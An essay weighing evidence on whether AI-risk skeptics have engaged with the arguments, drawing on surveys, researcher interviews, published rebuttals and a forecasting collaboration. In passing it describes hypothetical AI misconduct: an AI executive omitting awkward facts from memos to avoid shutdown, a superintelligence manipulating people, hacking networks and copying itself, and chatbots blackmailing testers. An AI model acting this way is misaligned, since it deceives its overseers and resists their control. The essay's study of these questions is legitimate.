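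To test whether learning the arguments makes people worry, one has to present them to people who didn't seek them out, and the Harvard audience had chosen to come. Still, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that attendees who had heard a lot about the arguments were no more worried beforehand than those who had heard little. The event lasted about an hour and included a talk by Soares about his and Yudkowsky's book and a conversation in which the physicist Greg Kestin raised counterarguments. Afterward, nine of the fifteen people who had known only a little raised their estimate of the risk, and none lowered it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimate, and none raised it.

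The newcomers reported more worry after the talk, as one would expect if ignorance had kept them calm. But people who know little about a subject are easily persuaded of any view, and no comparison group spent the hour with a skeptic. Some attendees may also have felt they should report more worry after such a talk, even though the poll was anonymous.

Field's survey included a better-designed test, which randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings. Three were warnings, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who described a dramatic near future. The fourth was a *WIRED* article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Respondents rated the same nine statements before and after reading. Their answers shifted slightly toward concern, but the shift could have been due to chance, and there was no detectable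 difference between the effects of the warnings and the *WIRED* article.

Reading the arguments made no clear difference when respondents were randomly assigned to read them. This is only weak evidence against the ignorance explanation, because the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people continued past it, about 22 for each text. Field suggests that respondents may have been defensive, but they may also have found the readings unconvincing.

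Some readers said what they disliked. One complained that the text extrapolated from a graph, and that the same logic applied to Moore's law would eventually predict impossibly small transistors. Another saw "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Both are reasons not to change one's mind, and a reader could have them without knowing any of the four terms.

### Ninety-seven conversations

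A conversation gives a researcher more time to consider the argument than a short reading does, and it lets her respond. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine learning conferences. About three quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41 percent had heard of AI alignment.

Gates put two arguments to the researchers. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off. Gates illustrated the second argument with an AI chief executive that needs human approval for its plans and learns to leave awkward information out of its memos.

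For each argument, 55 of the 97 people said at some point that it was valid. This overstates agreement, because it includes people who also called the argument invalid elsewhere in the same conversation. Fifty-eight people said at least once that the first argument was invalid, so many were evidently thinking aloud.

Those who objected usually gave reasons. They said that nobody would design a system's objective that way, or that people would catch the problem through testing and oversight. Some pointed out that humans have alignment problems too, and that society copes. Worried researchers have replies to all of these objections, and some of the objections may be poor, but an interviewer who has heard them can't say that the skeptics have no reasons.

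The interviews also provide the best evidence that some researchers hadn't thought about the question before. Gates asked 58 people whether they had changed their mind about anything during the conversation, and 24 said they had. When Gates contacted the participants five or six months later, about half reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent said they had done something new at work because of the interview. These figures probably overstate how persuasive the interviews were, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed very unlikely to have changed their minds, and a "lasting effect" needn't mean more worry. Even so, people who had already weighed the arguments carefully would seldom report that one conversation had changed their beliefs for months.

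Researchers judged the argument similarly whether or not they had heard of alignment. Of the roughly 57 who hadn't, 30 accepted the first argument when Gates explained it. That is a little over half, compared with somewhat more than 60 percent of those who had heard of alignment. This suggests that many researchers who didn't know the literature were open to its main claim, though nearly half never accepted it after hearing it.

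All this took place before ChatGPT. Newspapers and heads of AI companies have since spent years discussing the risk of extinction, so a survey of what researchers knew in early 2022 is a poor guide to what they know now.

### Good reasons not to read

Researchers may have a good reason for not having studied the argument for AI risk. David Krueger, who later blamed the field's culture in his magazine column, listed sensible rules of thumb that count against it. People who predict that technology will bring disaster have usually been wrong. The argument is extreme, can't be tested by experiment, and doesn't describe a specific threat. It has little to do with how AI systems behave in a researcher's own experience. It resembles science fiction, and many of the people who make it are outsiders. Even if it is right, the danger may be too far off for useful work on it now.

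Krueger argued that nobody can examine every alarming claim, so people have to decide which ones deserve their time before knowing whether they are true. At first glance, someone who warns of an AI takeover can look much like someone who says the earth is flat. Krueger thought researchers might be right not to spend time on the subject. He also thought they shouldn't refuse to consider a well-made case from someone they respect, but he was unsure whether they had a duty to consider the subject if they had only seen a few headlines about Elon Musk.

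The editor of a newsletter on alignment research wrote that six of these rules remained quite compelling even after one knew the arguments, and that they made him distinctly more skeptical. Another reader suggested adding that researchers dismiss the danger because accepting it would make them the bad guys. Someone replied that this didn't belong on a list of *good* heuristics. It is useful to distinguish good heuristics from self-protective motives, because an observer who knows only that a researcher hasn't read the literature can't tell whether she skipped it to save time or to avoid thinking badly of herself.

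However, people sometimes conclude more from a rule of thumb than it justifies. Suppose that 99 out of 100 predictions of technological doom are false. A busy researcher could reasonably ignore the next one, but she couldn't reasonably say that there is no danger, since a 1 percent chance of human extinction would be alarming. It does no harm that she hasn't studied the arguments if she only skips a seminar, but it matters if she assures a reporter that nobody needs to worry.

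The researcher is herding only if she ignored the argument because the experts around her weren't worried. In that case she relied on their judgment and may be part of an information cascade. If she ignored it because it makes no testable predictions, she made a judgment of her own, even if a quick one.

### Skeptics who answer

People who find a danger implausible have little motive to write at length about it, so the published record makes skeptics look less thoughtful than they are. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) found hardly any scholarly work that develops the skeptical case systematically, although the case often appears in newspapers and on blogs. The paper therefore reconstructs three arguments, with explicit premises, from what critics had said in popular media.

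The Distraction Argument is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as misinformation and biased decisions. Swoboda and colleagues answer that attention isn't a fixed quantity. They point out that in 2024 California governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. That is a fair reply, but someone could make the Distraction Argument without having asked whether AI could cause extinction, so making it is poor evidence of having engaged with the case for risk.

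According to the Argument from Human Frailty, AI can threaten humanity only through people's carelessness, bad judgment or malice. Reducing these is worthwhile anyway, the argument goes, so there is little need to devote many resources to scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over. Swoboda and colleagues object that if "frailty" covers every decision that turns out badly, the claim is true of any technology and gives no guidance on what to do. If it covers only particular failings, they argue, someone may have to study the extreme scenarios to find out which failings matter.

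The third argument directly addresses the case for risk. Skeptics who make it accept that a superintelligence might one day exist and have goals that conflict with people's, but they say people would have many chances to stop it. The AI researcher Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in 2023 that such a system would depend on people for electricity and computer chips until the whole economy could run without people. They concluded that it would want to preserve humanity, as people have reason to preserve the plants that produce their oxygen.

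Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, manipulate people online, break into military networks and keep copies of itself in many places. They get most of these abilities from Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds people's in virtually every domain. A skeptic can answer that a definition doesn't show that anyone could build such a thing, or that being clever is enough to get chips out of a factory that people control. Swoboda and colleagues are more convincing about the earliest checkpoint, which is to not build a dangerous system at all. Developers have trouble predicting what their models will be able to do, and no leading lab joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. (One of the co-authors works for that institute.)

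The paper concludes that all three arguments fall short. That may be right, but if Richards's argument fails, it fails because he is wrong about what a superintelligence could do, not because he ignored the subject. The paper also says that it doesn't attribute the complete arguments to anyone, so we can't use it to judge how carefully a particular critic had thought.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) is a longer response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company, and say critics tell them its work will destroy the world. They have an obvious interest in whether the case for risk is right, but they quote the book at length and dispute it point by point.

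Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution. Natural selection produced people who love ice cream, which nobody could have predicted from the pressure to survive and reproduce, and they think training will produce AI systems with equally unpredictable desires. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can act only on genes, which contain none of what a person learns during life, whereas training directly adjusts every connection in an AI model. They think upbringing is a better comparison. A child raised where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably come to think so too.

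They also dispute the claim that people will get only one try at aligning a superintelligence. They expect many systems of intermediate power to come between harmless systems and one that could take over the world. Their example of intermediate power is Microsoft, which is hard to shut down but can't conquer humanity. They think developers could find and fix problems in these systems, as they have with chatbots. The book says that alien drives explain why some chatbots have blackmailed people in tests or praised Hitler, but Barnett and colleagues answer that these are human vices.

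Readers of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum found gaps in it. One pointed out that a superintelligence with ordinary human selfishness could be just as disastrous, so it hardly matters whether its desires are alien. Others objected to the demand for empirical evidence, because some of the behavior that worries people might not appear until systems are much more capable. The reply about intermediate systems also depends on what developers learn from a system that can't win still applying to one that can, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny. All these criticisms are about AI, and none requires a theory of why Barnett and colleagues are skeptical.

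### Eighty hours of homework

If skeptics disagree with worried people only because they haven't studied the arguments, studying the arguments should bring the two sides closer. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 and published the results in 2024. It recruited eleven skeptics and eleven worried participants, and asked each for the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity wouldn't recover for at least a million years.

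The skeptics read a long series of essays that makes the case for worrying, and most of them attended sessions where they could question specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and both had to summarize the other's position. They also argued on an online forum and looked for events that could happen before 2030 and would change their minds. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median worried participant.

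The two groups' estimates barely converged. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's fell from 25 percent to 20 percent. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI that spring, not to anything the skeptics had told them.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. When the institute asked everyone for the best arguments on each side, the worried participants' list of skeptical arguments closely resembled the skeptics' own. Both lists included the claims that many unlikely things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger rests on theory. The skeptics listed the worried participants' arguments about as accurately. The two groups also agreed that AI would probably surpass people at nearly all economically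 important mental work by 2100.

They differed over what would follow. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The worried participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. One of the most useful short-term questions was whether testers would find AI systems that could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but the institute calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5 percent of the gap.

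Another informative question was whether a participant's peers would change their minds about AI risk. Herding could explain this, but the institute thought it more likely that participants would take such a change as a sign that their peers had learned something. It couldn't separate the two explanations. Either way, even people who had spent weeks on the arguments expected to pay attention to what others concluded.

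The skeptics in this project weren't typical machine learning researchers. Nine were superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions, and only two were experts in a relevant field. The institute had picked them from an earlier tournament because they put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent and explained their forecasts well. They had already heard some of the arguments without being persuaded, so it is less surprising that further study didn't persuade them. A computer vision researcher who has read only a few headlines might respond differently, as some of Gates's interviewees apparently did. But the project shows that a person can understand the case for AI risk, spend the equivalent of two working weeks on it, and still think it almost certainly wrong.

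### Whom the reply covers

The reply that skeptics haven't engaged is therefore fair against a researcher who confidently dismisses the danger but, when asked, can't say what the argument is or where it fails. Gates's interviews suggest that many researchers in 2022 hadn't thought the matter through, but they don't show how many of those researchers confidently dismissed the danger. The reply doesn't apply to Richards, to Barnett and colleagues, or to an interviewee who heard the argument for the first time and immediately gave a reason for rejecting it. It also doesn't apply to someone who says she hasn't looked into the question, because she isn't claiming to know the answer.

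Even when the reply is fair, it doesn't show herding, since the researcher may have dismissed the danger using her own rule of thumb. The same question applies to a worried person who can't explain the argument. The nine newcomers at Harvard who raised their estimates had known little about the subject an hour earlier, so their alarm adds little evidence that AI is dangerous.
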